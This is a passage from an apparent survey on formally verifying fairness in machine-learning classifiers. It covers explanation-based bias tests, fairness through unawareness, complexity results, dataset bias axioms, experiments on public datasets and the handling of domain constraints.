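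Testing the unprotected features first can miss an explanation that contains a protected feature. In the earlier example, the college admits anyone who passed the exam and any man from a rich hometown. Suppose that only sex is protected. A man from a rich hometown who passed the exam has the explanations {E} and {M, R}. If the algorithm tests the hometown, then the exam, then sex, it drops the hometown, keeps the exam and drops sex. It returns {E} and misses the unfair explanation, {M, R}. Testing the exam before the hometown would have found it.

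An applicant could ask for every explanation instead, but there may be too many to read. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) point out in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the model. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes choosing which explanation to show as a challenge for the field. It also discusses a summary called formal feature attribution, which is the proportion of a decision's abductive explanations that contain a given feature.

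For the unemployed woman, the attribution of sex is 1/2, from which she could at least learn that the bank had a second ground for its decision. But the size of an attribution does not reliably indicate bias. Robin's hometown has an attribution of 3/5 in an unbiased decision, while Bob's sex and hometown have only 1/2 each in a biased one. If there are several protected features, even their separate attributions are not enough to determine whether the decision is biased, because they do not show whether some explanation uses none of those features.

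### The difficulty of each check

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared how hard it is for a computer to check the two kinds of fairness. They assumed that running the classifier on one instance takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Checking existential fairness is in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a single instance, such as Nancy. Bob's admission has no fair explanation if she has the same exam result and GPA as Bob and the classifier rejects her.

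Checking universal fairness is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in a class called Π₂ᵖ. It contains questions of the form "for every A, is there a B such that a quickly checkable condition holds?" A decision is universally fair if every set of the person's feature values meets one of two conditions:

- some instance with those values gets a different decision, so the set does not guarantee the decision;
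- the set still guarantees the decision after we remove its protected features.

A single instance is no longer enough to refute universal fairness. We have to find a set of feature values that includes a protected feature and show that these values guarantee the decision for every instance that has them.

Ignatiev and colleagues conjectured that the universal check is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᵖ, and later results imply that they were right. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) considers classifiers written as a disjunction of conjunctions, like the three ways of being admitted to the first college. It proves that deciding whether a given literal occurs in some prime implicant is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class obtained from Π₂ᵖ by exchanging "yes" and "no" answers. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a statement belongs to some minimal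 unsatisfiable subset, which was already known to be that hard. Marques-Silva reports the same hardness for deciding whether a feature occurs in some explanation of a given decision, and extends it to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. If there is only one protected feature, a decision is universally fair exactly when that feature occurs in no explanation, so the universal check is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᵖ.

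Simpler classifiers make both checks easier. The table uses results that Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) collected or proved in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. In a monotonic classifier, raising the value of a feature never lowers the class.

| Classifier | Existential fairness | Universal fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
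| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time | in coNP, and as hard as any problem there |
| Random forest, boosted trees or neural network | in coNP | in Π₂ᵖ, and as hard as any problem there |

For a decision tree, a program can list all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time and check them for protected features. By duality, a feature occurs in some contrastive explanation exactly when it occurs in some abductive explanation. The entry for universal fairness in monotonic classifiers reflects a more general result. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that whenever a program can compute one explanation in polynomial time, a single call to an NP solver can decide whether a given feature occurs in at least one explanation.

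These classes describe the worst case, and the existential check is often much easier than that. If there are few protected features and each has few values, an auditor can run the classifier on every combination of those values, even if the classifier is a large neural network. With one yes-or-no protected feature, one extra run is enough. The universal check can be hard even with so few protected features, because the unfair explanation may combine the protected feature with any of the unprotected ones. The unemployed woman's complaint is therefore harder to investigate than the bank's defence, unless the bank's rule is as simple as the one in the example.

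## Testing a whole classifier or dataset for bias

Darwiche and Hirth showed that a classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its decisions has an abductive explanation that contains a protected feature. Lisa's admission is not biased, but one of its two explanations, {G, R}, contains her hometown, which proves that the college's classifier is biased.

### From one explanation to a biased pair

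Half of the proof follows from the test for single decisions. A biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, that decision has at least one explanation, and every explanation of a biased decision contains a protected feature.

For the other half, suppose that some decision has an explanation with protected features in it.

1. Remove the protected features from the explanation. Because the explanation was minimal, the values that are left do not guarantee the decision.
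2. Some instance z therefore has all the values that are left but gets a different decision.
3. Give z the protected values from the original explanation, and call the result y. It has every value in the explanation, so it gets the original decision.
4. The instances y and z differ only in protected features and get different decisions, so the classifier is biased.

In Lisa's case, removing R from {G, R} leaves {G}. A good GPA alone does not guarantee admission, since Nancy has one and the college rejects her. Heather differs from Nancy only in coming from a rich hometown, and the college admits her. Lisa's explanation has therefore led us to two other applicants who receive different decisions only because of their hometowns.

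The complete reason gives the same answer without listing the explanations. Lisa's complete reason is G ∧ (E ∨ R), which becomes G if R is true and G ∧ E if R is false. These two formulas are not equivalent, so R must occur in at least one of her explanations, and the classifier is biased.

### April's clean explanations

When the test starts from a single decision, it works in only one direction. Darwiche and Hirth's second college shows why. It considers whether an applicant passed the exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has a good GPA (G), has work experience (W) and comes from a rich hometown (R). Only R is protected. The college admits Robin, April and Scott, who is not the Scott who applied to the first college.

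| Applicant | Description | Abductive explanations | Decision biased? | Reveals that the classifier is biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | E, ¬F, G, W, R | {E, ¬F, R}, {E, G, R}, {E, R, W}, {G, R, W} | yes | yes |
| Robin | E, F, G, W, R | {G, R, W}, {E, R, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, F, W}, {E, F, G} | no | yes |
| April | E, F, G, W, ¬R | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} | no | no |

Scott has applied before, so the college would reject him if he came from a poorer hometown. Neither of April's two explanations includes hometown, so an auditor who saw only her file would not detect this bias. Even if the college published a thousand correct explanations like hers, they would not show that the classifier is unbiased.

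To clear a classifier of bias, an auditor has to consider every possible decision. One way to do this is to check the prime implicants of the classifier's formula. The second college's formula has six, and four of them contain R. The auditor can leave redundant prime implicants off the list, although the shorter list can miss explanations of individual decisions. Together, the remaining prime implicants are still equivalent to the classifier, so if none of them contains R, the classifier cannot depend on R.

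### A single solver query

Ignatiev and colleagues test the whole classifier without computing any explanations. Their version of FTU is semantic, meaning that it concerns only the decisions and not how the classifier reaches them. They ask a solver for a counterexample to it:

for some u, p and q, κ(u, p) ≠ κ(u, q)

Here u is a choice of values for the unprotected features, and p and q are two choices for the protected ones. The solver receives two copies of the classifier that share their unprotected inputs but have separate protected inputs, and it searches for values that make the two decisions differ. If it finds them, it returns a pair of instances that prove bias. If it proves that no such values exist, FTU holds for every possible instance. For the first college, it could return a good GPA and a failed exam for u, "male, rich hometown" for p, and "female, poorer hometown" for q. These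 two instances are Bob and Nancy.

Changing one protected feature at a time always reveals a biased classifier, even though it can miss an individual biased decision such as Bob's. Ignatiev and colleagues prove this by turning p into q one feature at a time. The decisions for p and q differ, so the decision must change at some step. If we change Bob's sex first, he becomes Heather, and the college still admits her. If we then change Heather's hometown, she becomes Nancy, and the decision changes. The solver can therefore check each protected feature separately, which makes each search smaller.

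*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) seems to contradict this by showing that a system can be fair with respect to each of two protected attributes and still be unfair with respect to the pair. That can't happen if the classifier gives a decision on every combination of values, because the step-by-step argument then has the intermediate instances it needs. If Bob and Nancy were the only two applicants, no two people would differ in sex alone or in hometown alone, so the classifier would pass both separate tests even if it gave them different decisions.

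### Every decision can be easier to check than one

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that FTU holds exactly when every decision is universally fair. It also holds exactly when every decision is existentially fair, because that means no decision is biased. The bank and the unemployed woman disagree about whether it was fair to refuse her, but the bank's rule is unfair by both standards because it refuses employed women and accepts employed men.

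Ignatiev and colleagues prove that checking one decision for universal fairness is in Π₂ᵖ, but that checking all decisions at once is in coNP, which is believed to be an easier class. They call this "somewhat counter-intuitive". It happens because a single pair of instances anywhere in the input space is enough to refute FTU, and a computer can check such a pair quickly. For example, Scott and an otherwise identical applicant from a poorer hometown show that the second college's classifier violates FTU. They don't settle whether April's admission is universally fair, because that depends on what her own feature values guarantee.

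### A formula for all the biased decisions

A counterexample shows that biased decisions exist but not whom they affect. Darwiche and Marquis, in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, give a formula that describes all of them. Let Δ be the classifier's formula and R the only protected feature. They define:

∀R·Δ = (Δ with R true) ∧ (Δ with R false)

This formula describes the applicants whom the college would admit whatever their hometown. With several protected features, we repeat the operation for each. The biased admissions are those of everyone the college admits except these applicants, and the biased rejections follow in the same way from the negation of Δ:

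- biased positive decisions: Δ ∧ ¬(∀R·Δ)
- biased negative decisions: ¬Δ ∧ ¬(∀R·¬Δ)

The calculation is easy if the formula is a conjunction of clauses, because we can delete the protected literals from each clause. The first college's formula, G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R), already has this form. Deleting M and R leaves G ∧ E, so the biased admissions are those satisfying G ∧ ¬E ∧ (M ∨ R), which covers Bob, Heather and the first Scott. Applying the same method to the negation shows that the biased rejections are those satisfying G ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R, which covers Nancy.

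For the second college, the formula describes six kinds of applicant who get in only because they come from a rich hometown. Four of them, including Scott, passed the exam and had applied before. The other two failed the exam but have a good GPA and work experience. The college rejects the six kinds of applicant who have the same records but come from poorer hometowns, so 12 of its 32 possible decisions are biased.

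The deletion step takes time proportional to the length of the formula, but it requires both Δ and its negation to be written as conjunctions of clauses. Rewriting a large classifier in that form can make the formula far longer.

### Bias in a dataset

Ignatiev and colleagues apply the same idea to the records used to train a classifier. A dataset is biased, in their sense, if it contains two rows with the same unprotected features, different protected features and different classes. They find out whether it does in three steps:

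1. Group the rows by their unprotected features.
2. For each group, record which classes occur in it and which combinations of protected values occur in it.
3. Report bias if any group has more than one class and more than one combination of protected values.

With a hash table for the groups, the running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The algorithm is correct even though it never compares rows in pairs. Every reported group contains two rows with different protected values. If their classes differ, they form a biased pair. If their classes are the same, some third row in the group has a different class. Its protected values must differ from those of at least one of the first two rows, so it forms a biased pair with that row.

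Their example is a small dataset about which students enjoy a hike, with gender as the protected feature:

| Student | Sunny | Windy | Classes | Exams | Gender | Enjoys the hike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | 1 | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | 0 | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes | 0 | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | yes |

Two standard machine learning packages produced a decision tree that fits all five rows but tests only gender, so it is as biased as a classifier can be. But the dataset is not biased, and the rule "sunny and no classes" fits it equally well without using gender. Adding a student with gender 0 who had the same conditions as student 1 but did not enjoy the hike would make the dataset biased. If the added student had gender 1 instead, the data would be inconsistent, but pairing that student with student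 1 would not give evidence of bias.

A consistent dataset is unbiased if and only if deleting the protected features leaves no two rows with the same features but different classes. A developer can then use the remaining features to train a classifier that fits the data perfectly and satisfies FTU, though some of those features may be proxies for the protected ones. If the dataset is biased, any classifier that fits every row is biased too. The most accurate fair classifier in that case gives each group of rows with the same unprotected features the most common class in that group.

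### Axioms for dataset bias

Ignatiev and colleagues defend this definition with a theorem. They consider every possible criterion that sorts datasets into biased and unbiased ones, and they require it to have five properties:

- The coding of the data makes no difference. We can rename values and classes, or merge two features into one if both are protected or both are unprotected.
- A dataset in which everyone has the same protected values is unbiased. Records about people of one race cannot show racial bias.
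- Removing unprotected features never makes a biased dataset unbiased. If we ignore the applicants' ages, we lose information that could have justified the decisions.
- Whenever a dataset is biased, two of its rows are enough to prove it.
- The criterion discriminates between datasets. It finds at least one dataset biased, and at least one unbiased that has several classes and several combinations of protected values.

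Only FTU has all five properties. We can show this by merging all the unprotected features into one and all the protected features into another. Since we can rename the values freely, the criterion can depend only on whether two values are equal. It must find bias in two rows of different classes, and by the second property their protected values must differ. The only remaining question is what it requires of their unprotected values.

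If the definition of bias required the unprotected values to differ, removing all the unprotected features would make every dataset unbiased, which would violate the third property. If it placed no condition on those values, every dataset with several classes and several combinations of protected values would count as biased, by the three-row argument, which would violate the fifth property. The definition must therefore require the unprotected values to be equal, which is FTU.

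The theorem depends mostly on the fourth property, which excludes every statistical criterion from the start, because two rows are not enough to show that a lender accepts 40% of women and 80% of men. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that the property is restrictive and justify it by the need for simple explanations. Somebody who prefers demographic parity can reject this property without disputing the theorem.

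A sixth property also seems reasonable: adding an irrelevant unprotected feature, such as shoe size in a decision about loans, should not affect the verdict. No criterion has all six. FTU is the only candidate, and it fails because we can add to any biased dataset a column with a different value in every row, such as the account number in a bank's records. No two rows then agree on their unprotected features, so the dataset becomes unbiased under FTU.

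The account number is less of a problem when we test a classifier, because the solver can generate a hypothetical man and woman with the same number. The problem returns if we add a constraint that no two clients can share a number.

### The experiments of 2020

Ignatiev and colleagues tried both tests on four public datasets. Adult, Compas and German are described above. The fourth, Ricci, comes from a US Supreme Court case about an exam used to decide which firefighters to promote. The protected features were race and sex for Adult, five racial categories and sex for Compas, sex and age for German, and race for Ricci.

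For each dataset, they trained ten XGBoost models, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. Each model had 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They then tested every model separately for each protected feature, which made 110 solver queries.

| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features after encoding | Is the dataset biased? | Queries | Queries that found no bias | Average seconds | Longest query (seconds) |
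|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14,113 | 65 | yes | 20 | 0 | 12.22 | 63.77 |
| Compas | 6,172 | 46 | yes | 60 | 2 | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| German | 1,000 | 1,073 | no | 20 | 0 | 87.08 | 1,062.32 |
| Ricci | 118 | 235 | no | 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Only two queries showed a model to be fair. Both concerned the racial category "Other" in the Compas data, and both models were biased on the other five protected features, so all 40 models were biased on at least one. Ignatiev and colleagues were not surprised, since the training did not identify which features were protected. The queries were fast enough to be practical for models of this size, although one query on the German data took almost 18 minutes.

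They also looked for fair classifiers that were short lists of rules. For Ricci, two rules fit the data perfectly but needed 68 literals, while four rules with seven literals in total reached 97.5% accuracy. For Compas, no fair classifier can exceed 69.73% accuracy on the data, partly because of the fairness requirement and partly because some defendants have identical features but different outcomes.

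### Datasets in which few people are alike

The favorable verdicts on German and Ricci may reflect the sizes of the datasets rather than the fairness of the data. Ignatiev and colleagues highlight the verdict on Ricci because it guarantees that a fair and perfectly accurate classifier exists.

The test can find bias only where at least two rows have the same unprotected features. Adult has 217 times as many rows as yes-or-no features and Compas has 134 times as many, so many people in them probably have identical records. German has fewer rows than features, and Ricci has half as many rows as features. Ricci originally had only five features, but the encoding increased this to 235 by turning each value of a feature, such as each exact exam score, into its own yes-or-no feature.

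The encoding itself does not change the verdict, because two rows that agree before it also agree after it. The large number of features reflects how finely the original features divide people. Two firefighters with scores of 70.1 and 70.2 count as different, so exam scores can make rows distinct just as the account number does. If no two of the 118 firefighters have the same scores and position, the dataset passes whatever the outcomes were, even if every white firefighter was promoted and no Black firefighter was.

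The hiking data pass for the same reason, since each of the five students had different conditions. The German dataset is inconsistent, meaning that at least two rows agree on every feature but have different classes. Such a pair does not count as evidence of bias because its rows also agree on sex and age. Rounding amounts and scores to broad bands would produce more matching rows and might change either result. An "unbiased" result therefore means little without the number of rows that had a match.

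### Conditions for a fair decision

A yes-or-no test does not help anyone choose among the 40 models, because all of them are biased. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues object that such a test is too restrictive for practical use. They look instead for conditions that guarantee a classifier's decisions are unbiased. For the first college, two such conditions, "a poor GPA" and "a pass in the exam", together cover every unbiased decision.

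Their program first finds a set of boxes, each of which gives a range for every feature, that together contain every biased decision. The boxes may contain some unbiased decisions as well. It then looks for simple conditions that keep an instance outside all the boxes. Suppose there are two numerical features and two boxes:

- x₁ above 1 and at most 5, with x₂ above 3 and at most 8
- x₁ above 4 and at most 7, with x₂ above 2 and at most 6

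Four single-feature conditions avoid both boxes: x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8. The program then combines conditions that were not enough alone. For example, x₁ > 5 avoids the first box and x₂ > 6 avoids the second, so "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6" avoids both. Every condition the program returns is correct even if it stops early, and if it runs to the end, the conditions together cover everything outside the boxes.

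Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests of 5 to 13 trees, with sex as the only protected feature, on data held back from training and on 100,000 random instances. For each dataset, the table shows the range across six forests of the share of instances inside the boxes. This share is an upper bound on the share that received a biased decision.

| Dataset | Held-back data | Random instances |
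|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3% to 1.4% | 11.3% to 34.8% |
| German | 23.0% to 37.5% | 34.9% to 48.6% |
| Health (ten-year mortality) | 0.8% to 2.0% | 2.7% to 25.9% |

On the Adult data, all these forests would probably have failed the yes-or-no test, but sex could have affected the decision for at most about one real person in 70. The figures were much higher for random instances, so a measure of bias depends heavily on whether it counts real people or possible ones. The rows of the German data passed the dataset test, but the forests trained on them had the most potential bias.

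For the largest forests, ten conditions covered about 90% of the held-back Adult and Health data, and 20 covered 80% of the German data. The program took about 30 minutes for Adult, five minutes for German and 13 seconds for Health when it stopped after six rounds. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the forest.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite regions, where a program does discriminate. Its tool, Remi, learns rules from sampled pairs of people, so it works on programs too complex for a solver but proves nothing about the cases it did not sample. The rules cut discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70% when used as a filter on neural networks. Remi also changes unprotected features that depend on protected ones, so it can report discrimination in a program that satisfies fairness through unawareness (FTU).

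### Measuring the extent of bias

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved from finding one counterexample to measuring how many there are. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) point out that most benchmark models in this research are unfair, so another counterexample adds little. A set of decision trees divides all possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives the same output throughout each box. Their program, BoxQTE, uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that contain counterexamples. It can stop at any time and give lower and upper limits on the share of inputs affected.

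They also relax the requirement that two people have identical unprotected features, allowing small differences up to a chosen tolerance. This change alone would count almost every classifier as unfair, because any cut-off on income, for example, separates some people whose incomes are nearly equal. They therefore count a violation only if the classifier's confidence in its decision is above a chosen level.

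In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the boxes from which a change to protected features alone can move the model's output by more than a set amount. Their tool, XCount, splits the problem into parts and estimates the total, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a chosen level of confidence. On 3,194 test problems with 10 to 100 trees, it was about ten times faster than the alternatives. The count fell when they trained models with regularization, which penalises complexity. But the count gives every box the same weight, regardless of how many applicants, if any, fall in it.

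Weighting inputs by how common they are among real people requires a probability distribution over the inputs. *Justicia* uses one to verify group measures such as statistical parity, which fairness through unawareness (FTU) does not cover. Its results can change if the population changes, whereas a proof of FTU holds for any population.

Even one counterexample can be difficult to find for a neural network. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that uses a double network, which works like the two copies in the solver query. PyFair found biased pairs that ordinary testing had missed, including some in networks that had been retrained with other researchers' methods to remove bias. In principle it can also prove that no such pair exists, but the number of paths through a network and the computation the solver needs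 usually prevent it from finishing.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) first tries to certify that a network ignores the protected features. If it finds a counterexample instead, it searches nearby for clusters of discrimination. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) avoids this search by starting with networks that a verifier has proved fair for every possible input, then training them with a method that preserves that property.

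## When some combinations of features are impossible

The tests so far treat every combination of feature values as a possible instance. Suppose the first college lets people sit its entrance exam only if they have a good GPA. Then nobody can pass the exam with a poor GPA, so four of the sixteen kinds of applicant cannot exist. A bias test that includes such instances can report discrimination where there is none or miss real discrimination.

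### Where constraints come from

A constraint is a rule that rules out some combinations of feature values. The college's constraint is E → G, which rules out passing the exam without having a good GPA. Many constraints are facts about the world or the law. For example, anyone on maternity leave has a job, and a student who has taken an advanced course has also taken its prerequisites.

Other constraints come from how a designer encodes the data. One-hot encoding replaces a feature with several values with one yes-or-no feature for each value, exactly one of which is true. For example, a person's month of birth becomes twelve features, which have 4,096 combinations of values, but only twelve of these describe a real month. Numerical cut-offs have a similar effect, since an income above $50,000 is also above $30,000.

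### Guarantees over possible instances

With constraints, an abductive explanation has to guarantee the decision only for instances that can exist. Let v be the instance, c its decision and X a set of features. X is a weak abductive explanation if:

for all possible instances x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c

As before, X is an abductive explanation if no smaller subset of it has this property. For a contrastive explanation, the altered instance that gets a different decision must also be possible. The table shows how the explanations of Lisa's admission change when the college restricts its exam.

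| | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can sit the exam | {G, E} and {G, R} | {G} and {E, R} |
| Only people with a good GPA can sit it | {E} and {G, R} | {G, E} and {E, R} |

Passing the exam now guarantees Lisa's admission by itself, because it implies a good GPA. Her GPA can no longer change on its own, because no one can pass the exam with a poor GPA. She could lose her place through a poor GPA only if she also failed the exam.

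Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) prove in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that abductive and contrastive explanations are still minimal hitting sets of each other under constraints. They also prove that every abductive explanation found without constraints contains one that is valid with them, so constraints can make abductive explanations shorter. Contrastive explanations can get longer, because every one found with constraints contains one found without them.

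Existing software can find the new explanations if we change the formula we give it. In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) treat the classifier as a function that is undefined on impossible instances. If Δ is the classifier's formula and C the constraint, they explain a positive decision with the prime implicants of C → Δ, and a negative one with those of C → ¬Δ. Both implications are true of every impossible instance, so such instances can never break a guarantee. For the college:

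(E → G) → (G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)) = E ∨ (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R)

The formula C ∧ Δ gives longer explanations, although it may look like a more natural choice. It treats impossible instances as rejected, so the features in an explanation must guarantee both that the instance is possible and that the classifier accepts it.

Gorji and Rubin compared the formulas on a decision tree that predicts recovery from a head injury. They trained the tree on three quarters of the data from a clinical trial of 6,945 patients. For one patient, the path through the tree tests five conditions. Without constraints, four are enough: the patient is not in age band 6, is not in age band 7, and is in certain categories for motor response and pupils. With the one-hot constraint, "in age band 1" can replace both statements about age, which makes the explanation shorter. C ∧ Δ gives a single explanation that mentions every feature.

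Most of the tree's positive predictions had an explanation with at most two conditions, with or without the constraint. For the other 5,440 instances, the constraint reduced the share whose shortest explanation had five conditions from 44% to 7%.

Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. In a second experiment, a decision tree predicted whether player X had won a game of tic-tac-toe. One finished board had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when two marks in one square were ruled out, and 46 when the players also had to take turns, with X going first. One of the 46 is that the bottom right square contains an O and the three squares next to it (including the centre) are empty. This guarantees a win for X. Every line through that O includes an empty square, and player O has at most two other marks, too few to complete a line elsewhere. A draw is impossible because the board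 is not full.

### Learning constraints from data

Writing the constraints by hand may be impractical for a large dataset. Yu and colleagues extract them automatically. Their program ignores the decisions and treats each feature in turn as the target to predict. It looks for short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data. From a few rows of the Adult data, for example, it derives the rules that every husband is married and that every married man is a husband.

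In tests on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, the program usually finished in under 30 seconds. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanation of each decision, for boosted trees on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
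| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

The longer contrastive explanations are more believable. Without the rules, changing one feature was nearly always enough to alter a decision, but the result often described someone who does not appear to exist. In one example, the classifier predicts a low income for a separated man who is "not in family", and changing "separated" to "married" reverses the prediction. Under the rules, a married man cannot be "not in family", so his relationship status has to change too.

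A rule without exceptions in the training data may still be false. On new data, the average rule held for about 99% of people. But the program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, so the proportion of people who break at least one could be much higher than 1%.

False rules are particularly dangerous in a search for bias, because they can exclude the people who suffer from it. For instance, Sonna and Grastien treat it as impossible for a single woman to borrow to buy a car, based on the German Credit data. Such women exist, and an auditor who relied on this rule would never notice if a lender refused all of them.

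Yu and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. Their program can identify which rules an explanation depends on by removing the rules one at a time and checking whether the explanation still guarantees the decision. A reader who disagrees with one of those rules can then reject the explanation.

### Coverage

Constraints can also produce explanations that are correct but obscure the reason for a decision. Suppose a test has 20 questions, and ten correct answers are enough to pass. An employer's classifier uses 21 features, one for each question and one for the overall result, and it hires everyone who passes. An applicant who answered every question correctly has 184,757 abductive explanations. One is that the applicant passed the test. Each of the others is a different set of ten correct answers, which guarantees a pass and therefore the job.

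Cooper and Amgoud (2024) give a general version of this example in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, and they remove the unwanted explanations by comparing coverage. The coverage of an explanation is the set of possible instances that have all the values in it. One explanation strictly subsumes another if it covers every instance the other covers and at least one more. "Passed the test" strictly subsumes each set of ten answers because it also covers people who passed by answering other questions correctly, so it is the only explanation that remains.

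Without constraints, this rule makes no difference, because one explanation can strictly subsume another only if the first is a proper subset of the second. Abductive explanations are already minimal, so none is a proper subset of another.

In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Gorji and Rubin considered this rule of preferring wider coverage but decided against it because it can eliminate shorter explanations. For the head injury patient, "not in age band 6 or 7" covers more people than "in age band 1", so the rule would discard the three-condition explanation and keep the one with four, whereas Gorji and Rubin report both.

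Comparing coverage also takes more computation. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking whether a weak abductive explanation passes their test is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᵖ, the class that contains universal fairness without constraints. They also describe a polynomial-time alternative that checks explanations only against a sample of instances, such as a dataset.

Checking explanations only against a sample takes less computation, but the resulting explanations can contradict each other. Suppose a program classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations can hold throughout a sample that contains no platypus, but a platypus does both, so they would classify it as both a mammal and a non-mammal. An explanation from a sample therefore cannot prove that a decision is unbiased, because it may not hold for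 someone outside the sample.

### Three decisions

Cooper and Bousdira base their definition of fairness on coverage. They use "PI-explanation" for an abductive explanation that no other abductive explanation strictly subsumes, so when there are constraints, an abductive explanation may not be a PI-explanation. Existential and universal fairness are defined as before, except that only PI-explanations count. Three of their examples show how constraints affect the fairness verdict.

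In the first, a company awards bonuses according to a formula that a machine has learned:

(m ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ g)

Here m means male, f means female and g means that the employee has achieved their goals. Both m and f are protected. This encoding makes the formula look biased if we ignore the link between m and f, because a man who has achieved his goals gets a bonus, but an employee who has also achieved their goals and for whom both m and f are false does not. For simplicity, Cooper and Bousdira assume that every employee is either male or female and not both, so no such employee exists. Among the possible instances, the formula is equivalent to g, which is the only PI-explanation of every decision.

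In the second example, a company refuses a bonus to all women, and the law allows only women to take three months' parental leave. A woman who has taken this leave wants to show that the company's decision was biased. The usual test compares her with a man who has also taken three months' leave, but no such man can exist. The test therefore detects no bias, even though the company considers only her sex.

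We get a better answer from the explanations, but only if we take coverage into account. The refusal has two abductive explanations, {female} and {took leave}. {took leave} is correct because everyone who took the leave is a woman. It contains no protected feature, so the company could use it to defend itself. But {female} also covers the women who did not take leave, so it strictly subsumes {took leave}. This makes {female} the only PI-explanation, so the refusal is unfair.

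In the third example, an adoption agency decides whether to place a child with a couple. It uses three features: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is of the same race as the second parent (s₂), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (s). Only s is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency's rule is:

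(s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s)

If any two of the three features are true, so is the third. This leaves five possible families.

| Child and first parent | Child and second parent | The two parents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| same race | same race | same race | approve |
| same race | different | different | reject |
| different | same race | different | reject |
| different | different | same race | approve |
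| different | different | different | reject |

The table shows that the agency approves a couple exactly when the two parents are of the same race. Without the constraint, though, the only explanation for approving the family in the first row is {s₁, s₂}, which means that the child is of the same race as both parents. This looks legitimate, so the decision appears universally fair. With the constraint, the decision turns out to be unfair, because {s} covers two kinds of family and {s₁, s₂} covers only one of them, which leaves {s} as the only PI-explanation.

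Both unfair verdicts depend on the preference for wider coverage. Someone who follows Gorji and Rubin in keeping every abductive explanation would accept {took leave} and {s₁, s₂}, and would call both decisions existentially fair. In these examples the preference seems right, since the wider explanation describes all of the classifier's behaviour, part of which is hidden if we look only at the narrower one. But the preference is an additional assumption about what makes a good explanation, and does not follow from logic alone.

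### When it is safe to ignore constraints

Ignoring a constraint that links protected and unprotected features can also make a fair decision look unfair. Cooper and Bousdira describe a free training course for people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, where maternity leave is a protected feature. Everyone on maternity leave is employed, so the rule is equivalent to "not employed" and every decision is fair. If that constraint is ignored, maternity leave seems to matter to the decision.

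When no constraint links protected and unprotected features, some verdicts are reliable even if we ignore the constraints. The table summarises what Cooper and Bousdira proved about single decisions.

| Constraints apply | Verdict on existential fairness | Verdict on universal fairness |
|---|---|---|
| only among protected features | "fair" is correct, "unfair" may be wrong | "fair" is correct, "unfair" may be wrong |
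| only among unprotected features | always correct | may be wrong either way |
| between protected and unprotected features | may be wrong either way | may be wrong either way |

The bonus example belongs in the first row. An example for the second row is a rule that accepts anyone with exactly one spouse and any man with none. If we ignore the legal limit of one spouse, the only explanation for accepting a man with one spouse is {one spouse}. Being male is not enough, because the rule would reject a man with two spouses. If we add the limit as a constraint, the rule accepts every man, so {male} becomes a second explanation and the decision is no longer universally fair.

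### Three tests for a whole classifier

The simplest way to adapt fairness through unawareness (FTU) is to compare only possible instances. Cooper and Bousdira call this constrained FTU:

for all possible instances x and y, if x_N = y_N then κ(x) = κ(y)

They also define two stricter tests. A classifier is existentially fair if every decision on a possible instance is existentially fair, and universally fair if every such decision is universally fair. Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained FTU.

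The reverse does not hold. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, a, b and c. Only a is protected, and it is true exactly when b and c differ (a = b exclusive-or c). The classifier outputs a.

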